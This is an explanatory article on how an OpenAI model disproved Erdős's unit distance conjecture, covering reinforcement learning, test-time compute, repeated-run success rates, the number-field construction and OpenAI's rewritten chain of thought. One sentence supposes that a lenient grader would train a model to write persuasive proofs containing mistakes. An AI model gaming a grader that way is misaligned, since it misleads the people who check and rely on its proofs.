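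## What reinforcement learning and longer thinking contributed

Some second-hand summaries of the disproof say that reinforcement learning guided the model's search. That is reasonable if it means that earlier training had made the model good at searching, but OpenAI has not reported that software scored and adjusted the model while it worked on the unit distance problem.

OpenAI did not mention reinforcement learning in its announcement. The phrase seems to come from a June 2026 interview in which Dan Roberts of OpenAI and the investor Matt Turck discussed exploration, sparse feedback, and informal reasoning as opposed to formal proof. Exploration and sparse feedback are standard topics in the theory of how models like this one learn, so someone could easily have mistaken a discussion of training for a claim about the run that disproved the conjecture.

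### What happens in training

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine which fragment of text it is likely to write next. In a simple version, the training software gives the model a problem with a known answer and has it write eight solutions. Suppose two are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so the right solutions are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below. The software then adjusts the weights to make every fragment of the right solutions slightly more likely and every fragment of the wrong ones slightly less likely. It repeats this with many problems.

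In symbols, let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes the text y in response to the problem x. Let R be the score of y and b the average score. The software moves θ a small step in the direction

(R − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x),

averaged over the attempts. The gradient, ∇_θ, points in the direction that raises the probability of y fastest, and the factor R − b determines whether the weights move that way or the opposite way, and how far. OpenAI's actual method is presumably more elaborate.

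A solution may contain tens of thousands of fragments, but it gets only one score, so the software can't identify which steps led to that score. A pointless detour in a successful solution is reinforced as much as the key idea. The method works only because useful habits, such as testing a claim on a small case, appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, and the difference adds up over many problems.

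Exploration matters because the model learns only from problems it sometimes solves. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, R − b is zero, and the weights don't change. The attempts therefore have to vary enough for one of them to work.

Formal proofs are easier to score, because a system like AlphaProof can use Lean to check them. Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose have no such checker and can be correct in many forms, so someone or something has to judge whether the argument holds. A lenient judge would train the model to write persuasive proofs that contain mistakes.

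OpenAI had been working on this difficulty for some time. Sequoia Capital notes that the 2025 Olympiad team had already applied reinforcement learning to "hard-to-verify tasks". In an April 2026 interview, Jakub Pachocki discussed extending reinforcement learning beyond easily verified subjects to longer tasks, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype*. The interview took place weeks before the disproof, and the new model may well have been trained this way.

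OpenAI hasn't said whether reinforcement learning contributed to the disproof. The newsletter issue *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists the training methods as undisclosed even for the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI sells, though it reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward their reasoning traces.

### What happens during the run

A trained model's weights normally stay fixed while it works on a problem. Two runs from the same prompt can still go in quite different directions, because the software picks each fragment of text partly at random.

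The model explores by writing. It might propose a construction, estimate how many unit distances it gives, and find too few. It can't erase text, so it backtracks by writing that the idea has failed and starting another. The failed attempt usually stays in the text, where it can make the same mistake less likely later. This is a kind of learning, but it is lost when the run ends because the weights don't change.

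The model also receives no reward while it works on a problem. If it rejects a lemma, it does so because the lemma failed a check it wrote out, and that check may be mistaken. Training affects the search only by making some moves, including checking, more likely than others.

People were already confusing the two stages when o1 came out in 2024. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning test, wrote that o1 used reinforcement learning "at inference time" (while it was answering) and speculated about where the reward signal might come from.

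Developers can run reinforcement learning on the problem they want to solve, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad. The system generated variations on each contest problem, tried to prove them, and kept updating its weights on the successes until it could prove the original. In such a case, it is accurate to say that reinforcement learning guided the search.

The simple version of this, which rewards only a complete solution, wouldn't help with an open problem, because the weights wouldn't change until the model had already solved it. The developers would have to supply easier variants of the problem, as AlphaProof did for itself, or reward partial progress. Either would amount to targeting the unit distance problem, which OpenAI says it did not do.

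### Why longer thinking helped

Extra computation helps little without the right training. Noam Brown said in a podcast interview, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, couldn't do much more with 10 million dollars than with 10 dollars. It had no productive way to use the extra time. Developers also had little reason then to spend much on each answer. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026), Brown puts the cost of a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under a penny.

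Even a modern model gains more from thinking on some tasks than on others. Thinking hardly helps with recalling Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, an example Brown gives. A person who doesn't know the date and can't look it up won't do any better after a week of thinking. Sudoku is at the other extreme, because anyone can eventually solve a puzzle by filling in random numbers and checking whether they fit.

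The unit distance problem resembles both in part. The model could hardly have reinvented all the theorems it used, however long it thought. But it also had to find a combination of them that worked, and it could search for one by trying one idea after another.

The model couldn't have found the proof by blind guessing, as one might solve a sudoku. Suppose a proof is 2,000 fragments long, with only two plausible choices for each fragment. That gives 2^2000, or about 10^602, possible texts, too many for any computer to check. Longer thinking helps only if training has already made the promising continuations much more likely than the rest. It therefore makes little sense to credit the proof to training or thinking time alone, since neither would have been much use without the other.

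The model's persistence probably helped too. Scientific American suggests that even the few mathematicians who looked for a counterexample would have been unlikely to follow such a tedious path without an early hint of success. Tsimerman told the magazine that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. The model's reasoning ran to about 125 pages, and a person would have had to work through most of them with no sign of progress.

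Better training can also replace much computation. People later got GPT-5.5 to produce the disproof with some steering. Brown told No Priors that GPT-5.5 could probably have done it without steering, using a general scaffold that listed strategies and investigated each one, for between $1,000 and $100,000. He said the new model had done it on a "dirt cheap" budget. He thinks the cost of this disproof probably falls by a factor of 10 to 100 with each new model.

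These figures are rough, and they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the new model may also have been larger than GPT-5.5 or trained on better text. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have to give the same network this problem before and after reinforcement learning, with the same budget each time. It does not appear to have published such a comparison.

### OpenAI's test of success against computation

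After verifying the proof, OpenAI tested the effect of longer thinking by measuring how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. It published a plot of the success rate against compute in its announcement. On the OpenAI Podcast, Chen called this plot the biggest proof that reasoning is effective, and said that with a lot of time the model "can get almost 50% correct". Another researcher put the success rate at around 50 per cent and said that the result was "really all about test time compute scaling".

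Neither of them gave a figure for the low end of the plot. The text of the announcement gives no figures. It refers to "our models" without naming them, whereas the researchers spoke of a single model. It also doesn't explain how OpenAI measured the compute, how many runs it made at each setting, or how it graded the answers.

A success rate of one half is a less precise estimate if it comes from only a few runs. Five successes in ten runs would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Fifty successes in a hundred runs would narrow the range to about 40 to 60 per cent.

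The grading matters even more, because the prompt allowed either a proof or a disproof. If OpenAI had marked only the verdict, a model that guessed at random would have scored 50 per cent. The researchers clearly meant something much harder, since they talked about solving the problem, and OpenAI had a pipeline for grading whole solutions. But a grader can make mistakes with long proofs, and OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether people checked any of these answers.

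OpenAI ran the test when it already knew that the proof was correct, so the graders had a valid argument to compare new answers with, which they had lacked the first time. If the runs were new, the rate didn't depend on whether the original run had been lucky. The model presumably couldn't have copied the proof from the web, since OpenAI published the plot and the proof on the same day.

OpenAI already knew a model could solve this problem, so the success rate on it is a poor guide to the rest of the collection. Someone planning to spend money on an open problem doesn't know in advance whether the success rate is one half or zero.

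It is also unclear whether the 50 per cent figure applies to the original run. The figure comes from the high-budget end of the plot, while Brown said that the disproof had first appeared "at a pretty low budget". He may have meant low by OpenAI's standards, which could include even the high end of the plot. But if the original run was nearer the low-budget end, its chance of success was smaller, perhaps much smaller, and OpenAI either got lucky or made more attempts.

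A single success rate is hard to interpret unless the model's budget is known. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that a score at one fixed level of spending is enough for most purposes if scores reliably level off early, but becomes less useful if they keep rising. Brown said that Britain's AI Security Institute had found models still improving after 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes judging models by curves of performance against compute. OpenAI's plot is such a curve for a single problem.

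### How repeated attempts change the picture

Suppose that each run has a chance p of producing a correct proof, and that the runs don't influence one another. The chance that one run fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k runs all fail is (1 − p)^k. So the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 0.02, a single run will almost certainly fail. But the chance that 50 runs all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a 64 per cent chance of at least one correct proof. Here is the same calculation for some other values:

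| Chance of success per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 50 runs | 200 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

How much one published proof shows about a model depends on how many runs OpenAI made. In a single run, a model that succeeds half the time is 25 times as likely to produce a proof as one that succeeds 2 per cent of the time, so if OpenAI made only one run, a success is good evidence that the model is strong. If OpenAI made 50 runs and published the best, the stronger model was almost certain to produce a proof, but the weaker one had a 64 per cent chance. The stronger model was then only about 1.6 times as likely to succeed, so the published proof is weak evidence of which model OpenAI had.

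Two different models seem to have produced correct solutions. If each model was run once and had a 2 per cent chance of success, both would succeed only one time in 2,500. At 50 per cent, both would succeed one time in four. So either the chance per run was well above 2 per cent or there were many runs.

The number of runs affects the cost and how much a mathematician who could run the same model only once should expect from it. Many runs would not make the proof less impressive as mathematics. Even many runs would be unlikely to succeed if the model had almost no chance on each one. At one in a million per run, OpenAI would have needed nearly 700,000 runs for an even chance of at least one success.

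The formula also gives a way to test Chen's claim about reasoning. A rising curve is not enough to support it, because success rises with compute even if the extra compute only goes to more short attempts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* raises this question about o1 and o3, and compares them with an experiment called *Large Language Monkeys*, in which researchers ran models tens, hundreds or thousands of times and kept the best solution. The charts in this comparison have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor, so a steady climb can require a steep rise in compute.

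If a short run solved the unit distance problem 2 per cent of the time, about 35 short runs would have an even chance of including a success. A single long run that succeeded half the time would be better value if it cost less than those 35 runs. If it cost more, repeating short runs would be better, provided that someone could recognise the right answer. The researchers' remarks give only the top of the curve, which isn't enough to make this comparison.

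Correct proofs are hard to recognise. With a 2 per cent success rate, 50 runs produce on average one correct proof and 49 failures. If an automatic grader wrongly approves one failure in 50, it will pass about one bad proof for every good one, and a number theorist will have to tell them apart. With a 50 per cent success rate, the same grader would pass only about one bad proof for every 50 good ones. Longer thinking therefore makes a correct proof more likely and also saves work for the people who check the proofs.

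## The construction the model found

The model disproved the conjecture by generalising the construction that had led Erdős to propose it. Erdős's grids have many unit distances because some whole numbers factorise in many ways among the complex numbers. The model applied this idea to a sequence of ever larger number systems, where the advantage doesn't fade as the number of points grows.

### Erdős's grid in complex numbers

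A Gaussian integer is a complex number a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers. The Gaussian integers form a square grid in the plane. The squared distance from 0 to a + bi is a² + b², which equals (a + bi)(a − bi), the number times its conjugate. So the grid points at distance √m from 0 are the Gaussian integers w with w·w̄ = m, and one can find them by factorising m.

The number 5 is prime among the ordinary integers, but among the Gaussian integers it factorises as (1 + 2i)(1 − 2i). The only solutions of w·w̄ = 5 are these two factors and their products with i, −1 and −i. These solutions are the 8 grid points at distance √5 from the origin, the knight's moves described earlier.

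For 65 = 5 · 13, w needs one factor of 5 and one factor of 13, which factors as (2 + 3i)(2 − 3i). The product (1 + 2i)(2 + 3i) is −4 + 7i, and (1 + 2i)(2 − 3i) is 8 + i. Both lie at distance √65 from the origin, because 16 + 49 and 64 + 1 both equal 65. With two choices for the factor of 5, two for the factor of 13 and four for the multiplier (1, i, −1 or −i), there are 16 such points. Primes like 5 and 13 are called split primes, and a product of k different split primes gives 4 · 2^k points.

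The gain fades because each new prime is larger than the last but still only doubles the number of neighbours each point has. A distance of √m has to fit inside the grid, so the grid needs about m points. Multiplying m by another split prime p therefore multiplies the number of points n by about p. If every step used a prime of the same size, each point would have about n^g neighbours, where g = log 2/log p. This exponent is 0.27 for p = 13, 0.15 for p = 101, and 0.05 for a prime near a million.

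Erdős couldn't keep using the same prime. For 5² = 25, the choices for w are (1 + 2i)², (1 + 2i)(1 − 2i) and (1 − 2i)², which is three instead of four. Using 5 k times gives only k + 1 choices instead of 2^k. He had to use larger and larger primes, so g fell to 0.

### Fixing the primes and enlarging the field

A number field is made by adding some roots of polynomials to the rational numbers, and its degree is the number of rational coefficients needed to specify an element. Adding i gives a field of degree 2. Adding √3 as well gives a field of degree 4, whose elements are a + bi + c√3 + di√3 with a, b, c and d rational. Each field has its own version of the whole numbers, called algebraic integers, which are the elements that solve polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1.

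An ordinary prime can split into more factors in a larger field. In the field of degree 4, 13 equals (4 + √3)(4 − √3), and each of these factors splits again into a conjugate pair, so 13 has four prime factors. Multiplying one factor from each pair gives four possible products. One is −2 + 3i, which is also a Gaussian integer. Another is (5 − 3√3 i)/2, which is new and also lies at distance √13 from 0, because 25/4 + 27/4 = 13. The field also has twelve possible multipliers instead of four, so 13 gives 48 numbers at distance √13, compared with 8 among the Gaussian integers.

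A prime splits completely if it has as many different prime factors as the degree of the field. In a field of degree D that contains i, those factors form D/2 conjugate pairs, so there are 2^(tD/2) ways to choose one factor from each pair for t such primes. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao roughly estimates how many neighbours this gives each point. If the primes are all of size about T, the set needs about n = T^(tD/2) points, and each point has about n^g neighbours, where g = log 2/log T does not depend on the degree.

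Erdős kept D fixed and increased t, which forced T up. The model kept the primes fixed and increased D, so n goes to infinity while log 2/log T stays constant. This estimate leaves out several losses, and most of the proof is about controlling them.

Arul Shankar comments in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues that number theorists in some areas often fix a prime and vary the field. Letting the degree grow as well is much less common, especially for a problem in a fixed dimension like this one.

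### Absolute value 1 in every embedding

Replacing every √3 with −√3 in the field of degree 4 preserves all sums and products. An embedding is a way of placing a field among the complex numbers that preserves its arithmetic. The element 4 + √3 is about 5.73 in one embedding and 2.27 in another. A field of degree D has D embeddings, and the construction uses all of them.

To get unit distances, the model needed many elements with absolute value 1 in every embedding. The construction first places its points in a space with one coordinate for each conjugate pair of embeddings, so a step of length 1 in one coordinate would be useless if it were enormous in another. An element can have absolute value 1 in some embeddings but not others. For example, the four roots of x⁴ − x³ − x² − x + 1 = 0 are the values of a single element in four embeddings. Two of them have absolute value 1, but the other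 two are about 1.72 and 0.58.

The model avoided this by using CM (complex multiplication) fields. It started with a totally real field L, meaning that every embedding of L contains only real numbers, and added i. Complex conjugation then works the same way in every embedding, so if u times its conjugate equals 1 in one embedding, it equals 1 in all of them.

Such elements are easy to make, since any nonzero α divided by its conjugate has absolute value 1. For example, (1 + 2i)/(1 − 2i) = (−3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². The denominator's only prime factor is 5. The denominators in the model's construction likewise have prime factors only from its fixed set of primes, so they don't grow with the field.

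### The pigeonhole step

The factorisations above are unusually simple. In most large fields, numbers don't factorise uniquely into primes. For example, when √−5 is added to the rationals, 6 equals both 2 · 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of the four factors can be broken down further.

Number theorists restore unique factorisation by factorising ideals instead of numbers. An ideal is a set of algebraic integers that contains the sum of any two of its members and the product of any member with any algebraic integer in the field. The multiples of a single number form an ideal, but some ideals can't be formed this way. Every nonzero ideal factorises into prime ideals in exactly one way.

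A split prime therefore provides conjugate pairs of prime ideals, which may not correspond to numbers. If there are m pairs, choosing one ideal from each and multiplying them can produce 2^m different ideals. Two ideals belong to the same class if multiplying one by some element of the field gives the other. The number of classes is called the class number of the field, h.

By the pigeonhole principle, at least 2^m/h of the ideals share a class. We fix one of them. Each ideal in the class is the fixed one times some element α, and dividing α by its conjugate gives an element with absolute value 1 in every embedding. Different ideals give different elements, so with 10 pairs and a class number of 20, for example, the 1,024 ideals give at least 52 such elements.

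If L has degree f and t primes split completely, there are tf pairs. If the class number is also at most H^f for some constant H, the construction yields at least (2^t/H)^f elements. This bound grows exponentially with f when 2^t is greater than H.

### From many dimensions to the plane

These elements will be the differences between points of the final set. To find a set in which many of those differences occur, the model used a high-dimensional lattice, a regular arrangement of points like a grid.

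The real numbers a + b√2, with a and b integers, lie arbitrarily close together on the line, but the pairs (a + b√2, a − b√2) form an evenly spaced lattice in the plane. Similarly, listing the values of each algebraic integer of the CM field under f embeddings, one from each conjugate pair, gives a lattice with f complex coordinates. The model used a slightly finer lattice, with a fixed denominator, so that it also contains the elements of absolute value 1.

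The next step is to shift this lattice and keep only the points whose coordinates are all at most R in absolute value. Adding one of the special elements moves every coordinate by exactly 1, so most points near the middle of this region stay inside it. For example, two discs of radius 10 whose centres are 1 apart share about 94 per cent of their area.

With f coordinates, the shared fraction is about 0.94^f, which shrinks quickly as f grows. But a larger R brings the base as close to 1 as needed, while the number of special elements grows by a fixed factor greater than 1 for each unit of f, so this growth can outweigh the loss. The model averaged over all shifts of the lattice to show that some window keeps enough of the pairs.

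It then kept only the first coordinate of each point, which is a complex number and therefore a point in the plane. No two points land in the same place, because their difference is nonzero and an embedding sends only 0 to 0. Two points that differ by a special element land exactly 1 apart.

The exponent comes from comparing two exponential rates. Write γ for t log 2 − log H, which is positive when 2^t is greater than H. *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* shows that a suitable window gives at least ½e^(γf/2) · n unit pairs. The lattice points also can't be too close together, so the window contains at most e^(Bf) of them, for some constant B. This means that f is at least log n/B, and so the number of unit pairs is at least

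½ n^(1 + γ/(2B)).

The proof takes δ = γ/(4B), and the other half of the gain more than cancels the factor of ½ when n is large. Neither γ nor B depends on f, so δ doesn't shrink as the sets grow.

### Keeping the class number under control

The argument requires fields whose class number is at most H^f, where H stays fixed as f grows. A field's discriminant, a whole number that measures how thinly its lattice of algebraic integers is spread, limits its class number. For a field of degree D, the root discriminant is the D-th root of the discriminant's absolute value. If the root discriminant stays below a fixed bound, a theorem of Minkowski gives the required H.

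In most obvious sequences of fields, such as those built by adding √3, √5, √7 and so on, the root discriminant keeps growing. It grows because of ramification, which means that an ordinary prime has a repeated factor in the new field. For example, 2 ramifies in the Gaussian integers because it equals −i(1 + i)². An extension without ramification leaves the root discriminant unchanged, so the model needed an endless chain of such extensions, called an infinite class field tower.

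In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that some of these towers never end. Their method uses the tower's Galois group, which consists of the symmetries that rearrange the tower's numbers while preserving addition and multiplication and keeping every number in the bottom field fixed. A few symmetries, called generators, produce all the others, and equations called relations describe how the generators combine. In the groups used here, the number of symmetries of each finite layer of the tower is a power of one prime. If such a group has d generators and at most d²/4 relations, it is infinite, and so is the tower.

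The chosen primes must also split completely at every level of the tower. Each unramified prime in the bottom field has an associated symmetry, called its Frobenius element, and splits completely when that symmetry does nothing. The model added relations that make the Frobenius elements of the chosen primes trivial. It chose primes for which this would not reduce the number of generators, and Chebotarev's theorem guarantees that there are infinitely many of them. Each prime adds to the number of relations, but the number allowed grows with the square of d, so the added relations fit easily within the limit when d is large.

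### A worked example

Alon and colleagues give a small example of the whole construction. They allow only the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 to ramify in the tower of totally real fields, and require 101 to split completely. The first layer adds √5, √13, √17, √21 and √33 to the rationals.

An odd prime splits in such a field if each number under a root sign leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by that prime. For 101, the squares of 45, 35, 44, 18 and 29 leave remainders 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33. The square of 10 is 100, which has the same remainder as −1, so 101 still splits when i is added to the field.

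The five square roots correspond to five generators. The group starts with at most five relations, and making 101 split adds one. The tower is infinite because the total, at most six, is below the limit of 5²/4 = 6.25. A second split prime could bring the total to seven, so the criterion would no longer apply.

Adding i makes 2 ramify as well. The root discriminant is then at most r = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 · 17 = 510,510 at every level, and the class number is at most r^(2f), or about (2.6 × 10^11)^f. Taking one prime ideal from each pair above 101 would give only 2^f choices, far too few to exceed this bound.

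The mathematicians therefore use each pair k times. From a pair P and P̄ they can form P^a · P̄^(k − a) for any a from 0 to k, which gives k + 1 choices per pair and (k + 1)^f in all. The same inefficient repetition limited Erdős's construction, but here a single prime supplies f pairs. After dividing by the class number, at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f elements of absolute value 1 remain.

The bounds for the window require (k + 1)/r² to be greater than 18r/π. The smallest whole number k that satisfies this is about 7.6 × 10^17, which gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38. The sets are correspondingly large. Each time f increases by 1, the upper bound on the number of points gains about 6 × 10^18 digits.

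The exponent is so close to 1 partly because this k is barely large enough to work. Doubling it in the same formula would raise the gain to about 2.5 × 10^−20, which is still tiny, but the proof requires only a positive gain.

### What the model wrote and what people changed

The model's own version is harder to get explicit numbers from. It starts with a cubic field (one of degree 3) built from ℓ auxiliary primes and builds a 3-tower above it, in which the number of symmetries at each level is a power of 3. The model wrote that this choice "avoids all dyadic infinite-prime issues". One advantage is that the fields automatically stay totally real. If a real embedding became complex, complex conjugation would be a symmetry of order 2, and a group whose size is a power of 3 can't contain one.

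The model used many primes once each, rather than one prime many times as in the worked example. It made about d²/100 primes split, each with three factors in the cubic field, adding about 3d²/100 relations. That is well below the limit of d²/4 when d is large. The logarithm of H grows about as fast as ℓ log ℓ, while the number of split primes grows at least as fast as ℓ², so 2^t must exceed H for large enough ℓ. The model's proof gives no value for δ because it does not specify how large ℓ must be.

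Sawin suggested using a single split prime after he read the model's proof, and Victor Wang suggested using 2-towers, which the companion paper describes as slightly simpler to write down. Neither change corrected an error. The paper calls the model's balancing of ℓ against t "unnecessarily subtle" in hindsight, because earlier work had shown how to make infinitely many primes split in one tower.

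Sawin also strengthened almost every step in his own paper. The most useful change was probably dropping the requirement that the primes split completely down to the rationals. In a field with many square roots, the smallest primes that do so are usually very large, and large primes weaken the bound. Without that requirement, Sawin could use 22 primes between 2 and 179, including 2, 3 and 5. He also replaced the class number with the smaller relative class number and used a better bound for it.

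He allowed the 13 odd primes up to 43 to ramify in the base field. In his version of the criterion, the left side is 13 + 22 + 1 = 36, exactly the limit of 12²/4. The gain in the exponent is then about 3.88/275.06, or 0.0141.

| | The model | Alon and colleagues | Sawin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tower | 3-tower over a cubic field | 2-tower over the rationals | 2-tower over a quadratic field |
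| Primes supplying the unit distances | About d²/100 | One, 101 | 22, from 2 to 179 |
| Times each prime is used | 1 | About 7.6 × 10^17 | 6 to 50 |
| Gain in the exponent, δ | Positive, no value given | 6.24 × 10^−38 | 0.0141 |

### Better exponents

Sawin said that he had not optimised his choice of primes very carefully. *Optimizing explicit unit-distance lower-bound certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) treated the choice as a search problem, using a program that repeatedly altered good solutions and kept the best ones. With Sawin's 13 ramified primes, the program reached 1.0152 in less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer. With 67 ramified primes, the same framework gave 1.031.

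Others had already obtained better exponents. According to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a contributor called mlewko used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to choose 74 ramified primes and 1,082 other primes, which gave an exponent of 1.0318 the day after OpenAI's announcement. Eric Naslund, working with the same model, also improved the estimates for the class number and for how many lattice points fit in the window, and reached 1.0358 with only 39 ramified primes.

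In early July Tao still gave 1.0358 as the best lower bound on the exponent, but Emmerich reports that bounds posted on MathOverflow in June had passed 1.036. Both figures are far below the method's ceiling of about 1.243. Sawin obtained that ceiling by assuming that the relative class number causes no loss, so the real limit may be lower.

### How much of it was new

Most of the parts of the model's construction already existed. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used small split primes and the pigeonhole principle to study class groups, after a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. Alon and colleagues point out that Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed only one element from this argument, and that the size of its denominator mattered. The model's construction needed exponentially many elements, but their denominators only had to stay bounded.

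Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had worked out how to make chosen primes split in an infinite tower by adding Frobenius elements as relations. Their result is stronger than the model's proof required, since it gives infinitely many split primes. OpenAI credits their method in its edited proof. Mathematicians had also used lattices from such towers for decades to design codes and pack spheres in high dimensions.

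The use of fields of growing degree to make unit distances in the plane seems to be new. In his comments for the companion paper, Sawin explains why experts could easily have missed it. Someone generalising Erdős's grid would naturally try one larger field and let the number of points grow. The calculation would then give Erdős's bound again, because the dominant terms don't depend on the field. A field of degree 100 would look no more promising than one of degree 2, so they would have no reason to try a sequence of fields of growing degree.

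Jacob Tsimerman briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He considered letting the degree increase and found it "a very scary dynamic". One would have to choose how large the primes and the window should be and how much splitting to require, without much intuition for how these choices interact. When Gowers asked which hint would have helped an expert most at this stage, Sawin suggested trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime ideals bounded in size. He doubted that this hint would have reduced the rest of the proof to an exercise.

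Tao describes how people might have reached the disproof in two smaller steps. Using many square roots instead of a Golod–Shafarevich tower gives about n^(1 + c/log log log n) unit pairs, for some positive constant c. This is more than Erdős's grids give, and it disproves the sharp conjecture but not the looser one. Someone could then have noticed that a better tower would keep the exponent from falling toward 1 as n grows. The square-root construction came from work with Anthropic's Mythos model after OpenAI's announcement, so it doesn't show that anyone had been close to finding this easier route.

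So the step was large for combinatorial geometry and much smaller for algebraic number theory. Bloom calls the construction a natural but "highly non-trivial" generalisation of Erdős's, and says it provides no powerful new geometric tools. But a week after the announcement, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) used its main idea, number fields of growing degree, to disprove another of Erdős's conjectures in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. That conjecture says that a finite set of numbers must have nearly as many different sums or products as its size allows.

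The method looks much less promising for distinct distances, where the aim is to have as few different distances as possible. In the unit distance problem, each additional pair of prime ideals can double the number of choices. For distinct distances, Sawin estimates that a prime ideal of size N reduces the count only by a factor of 1 + 1/N. Ensuring that enough primes have the required property would increase the discriminant by far more than that.

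## What the chain of thought shows

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is the main public evidence of how the model found its construction. It is 125 pages long, but the model's answer, which contains the proof, takes up about three pages.

In the file's abstract, OpenAI calls the text a "rewritten summary" of the model's chain of thought, and in the announcement OpenAI calls it abridged. The original was presumably longer, but OpenAI hasn't given its length. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the file who or what rewrote the text, or how they chose what to cut.

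### What a rewritten text can prove

Anyone who knows enough number theory can check that the file leads from the problem to a proof. It is harder to establish whether the model reasoned through the same steps, because that depends on how closely the file follows the original chain of thought.

The rewritten chain of thought seems to be missing something from the start. Chen remembered the model looking up "unit" in a dictionary when it first used the web, but the text opens with Erdős's grid and shows no search. On page 10, the model corrects one of its guesses with a "MathOverflow-style" example, which may have come from the web or from its training data. Readers can't tell which from the rewritten version.

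The repetition in the text is a reason to trust it, because someone inventing a tidy story of the discovery would have cut most of the repeated passages. In the first 59 pages, the model considers at least six times whether placing several copies of a good point set side by side would help, and each time it concludes that it wouldn't. But the repetition could also come from summarising a very long original piece by piece.

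The passages Alon and colleagues quote from the chain of thought match the rewritten text word for word. The nine mathematicians were probably reading this version or one very close to it, so they don't provide an independent check.

Page counts are only a rough guide to effort, since one page might condense a paragraph or a dozen pages of the original. The text also can't rule out that OpenAI staff already had the idea. Gowers suggests that a lot of additional "actual thought" could lie behind each step the model writes down, a doubt that would apply even to the unedited original.

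### From the grid to number fields

The model begins by working out how many unit distances Erdős's grid has and how far a counterexample would have to exceed that number. It looks for a loophole in the problem's wording, finds none, and then tries other constructions.

One of them starts with d arbitrary steps of length 1 and takes every point reachable by using each step at most once. Ten steps give 1,024 points and 5,120 unit pairs. With n points, this construction has ½ n log₂ n unit pairs, which is fewer than the grid has when n is large, because each new direction doubles the number of points. In the grid, all the directions are combinations of two steps, one to the right and one up. The question on page 2 is therefore whether many directions of length 1 can come from a few basic steps, each repeated a modest number of times.

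The model tests the roots of unity, which are evenly spaced points on the circle of radius 1. The 30th roots of unity give 30 directions from only 8 basic steps. But for the m-th roots, the number of directions per basic step grows no faster than log log m, so this doesn't beat the grid either, and the model abandons the approach.

On page 42, the chain of thought returns to cyclotomic fields, the number fields generated by roots of unity. It uses a much better construction this time but gets only Erdős's bound. An ordinary prime splits completely in the m-th cyclotomic field only if it leaves remainder 1 when divided by m, so it must be larger than m. Larger fields therefore require larger primes, which cancels the gain.

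The model also tries to prove the conjecture. It considers shared neighbours, closed loops of unit steps, the rigidity of frameworks of equal bars, and Fourier analysis. None of this improves on the 1984 upper bound.

One of these attempts leads the model to number fields. It writes that any finite arrangement of points with given unit distances can be rebuilt using only algebraic numbers as coordinates. That might have helped to prove the conjecture, except that the numbers could have enormous degree. On page 6, the model suggests that the enormous degree could instead be a source of counterexamples, and writes, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

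In the rewritten text, the model spends most of its thinking on counterexamples, as Shankar remarked. He attributes this to some combination of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. A model that always prefers constructions would do well on false conjectures but waste time on true ones, where a model with good intuition would stop trying them. One transcript about a false conjecture can't show which explanation is right. OpenAI could help by publishing the model's reasoning on problems where the conjecture turned out to be true.

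### An idea the model set aside twice

The central idea appears long before the model treats it as useful. On page 8, the model supposes that a fixed prime splits completely in a field of high degree, and notes that this would give an enormous number of directions. With the prime 2, it estimates close to n² unit distances, far above the proven upper bound, and writes, "That cannot be right." On page 9, it considers a tower of fields with bounded root discriminant and a fixed prime that splits completely, which is close to what the final proof uses.

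The model sets the idea aside because the numbers involved might be too large. Each direction is a ratio α/ᾱ, a number divided by its conjugate. By the model's reasoning, α could be huge in some embeddings, and the set of points would then have to be huge to accommodate it. On page 28 the model returns to the same "dangerous thought" about a fixed prime, makes a rough estimate for towers with bounded root discriminant, and again concludes that the numbers would be too large.

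In between, and for several pages afterwards, the model's work in number fields is mostly on units, which are algebraic integers whose reciprocals are also algebraic integers. For example, 1 + √2 is a unit because its reciprocal is √2 − 1. A unit with absolute value 1 would give a direction with no denominator. On page 13 the model finds a type of field in which the number of independent units with absolute value 1 in one chosen embedding is about half the degree. If enough of these units were small in the other embeddings, the construction would disprove the conjecture without contradicting the 1984 bound.

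The model couldn't show that enough small units existed. The difficulty was the regulator, which measures how thinly the units of a field are spread. Even a small regulator wouldn't have been enough, because the units could be crowded in one direction and very sparse in the others. The model returned to this plan several times before concluding, on page 35, that it would work only if someone could supply fields with the right properties.

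### After "Suppose optimistically that"

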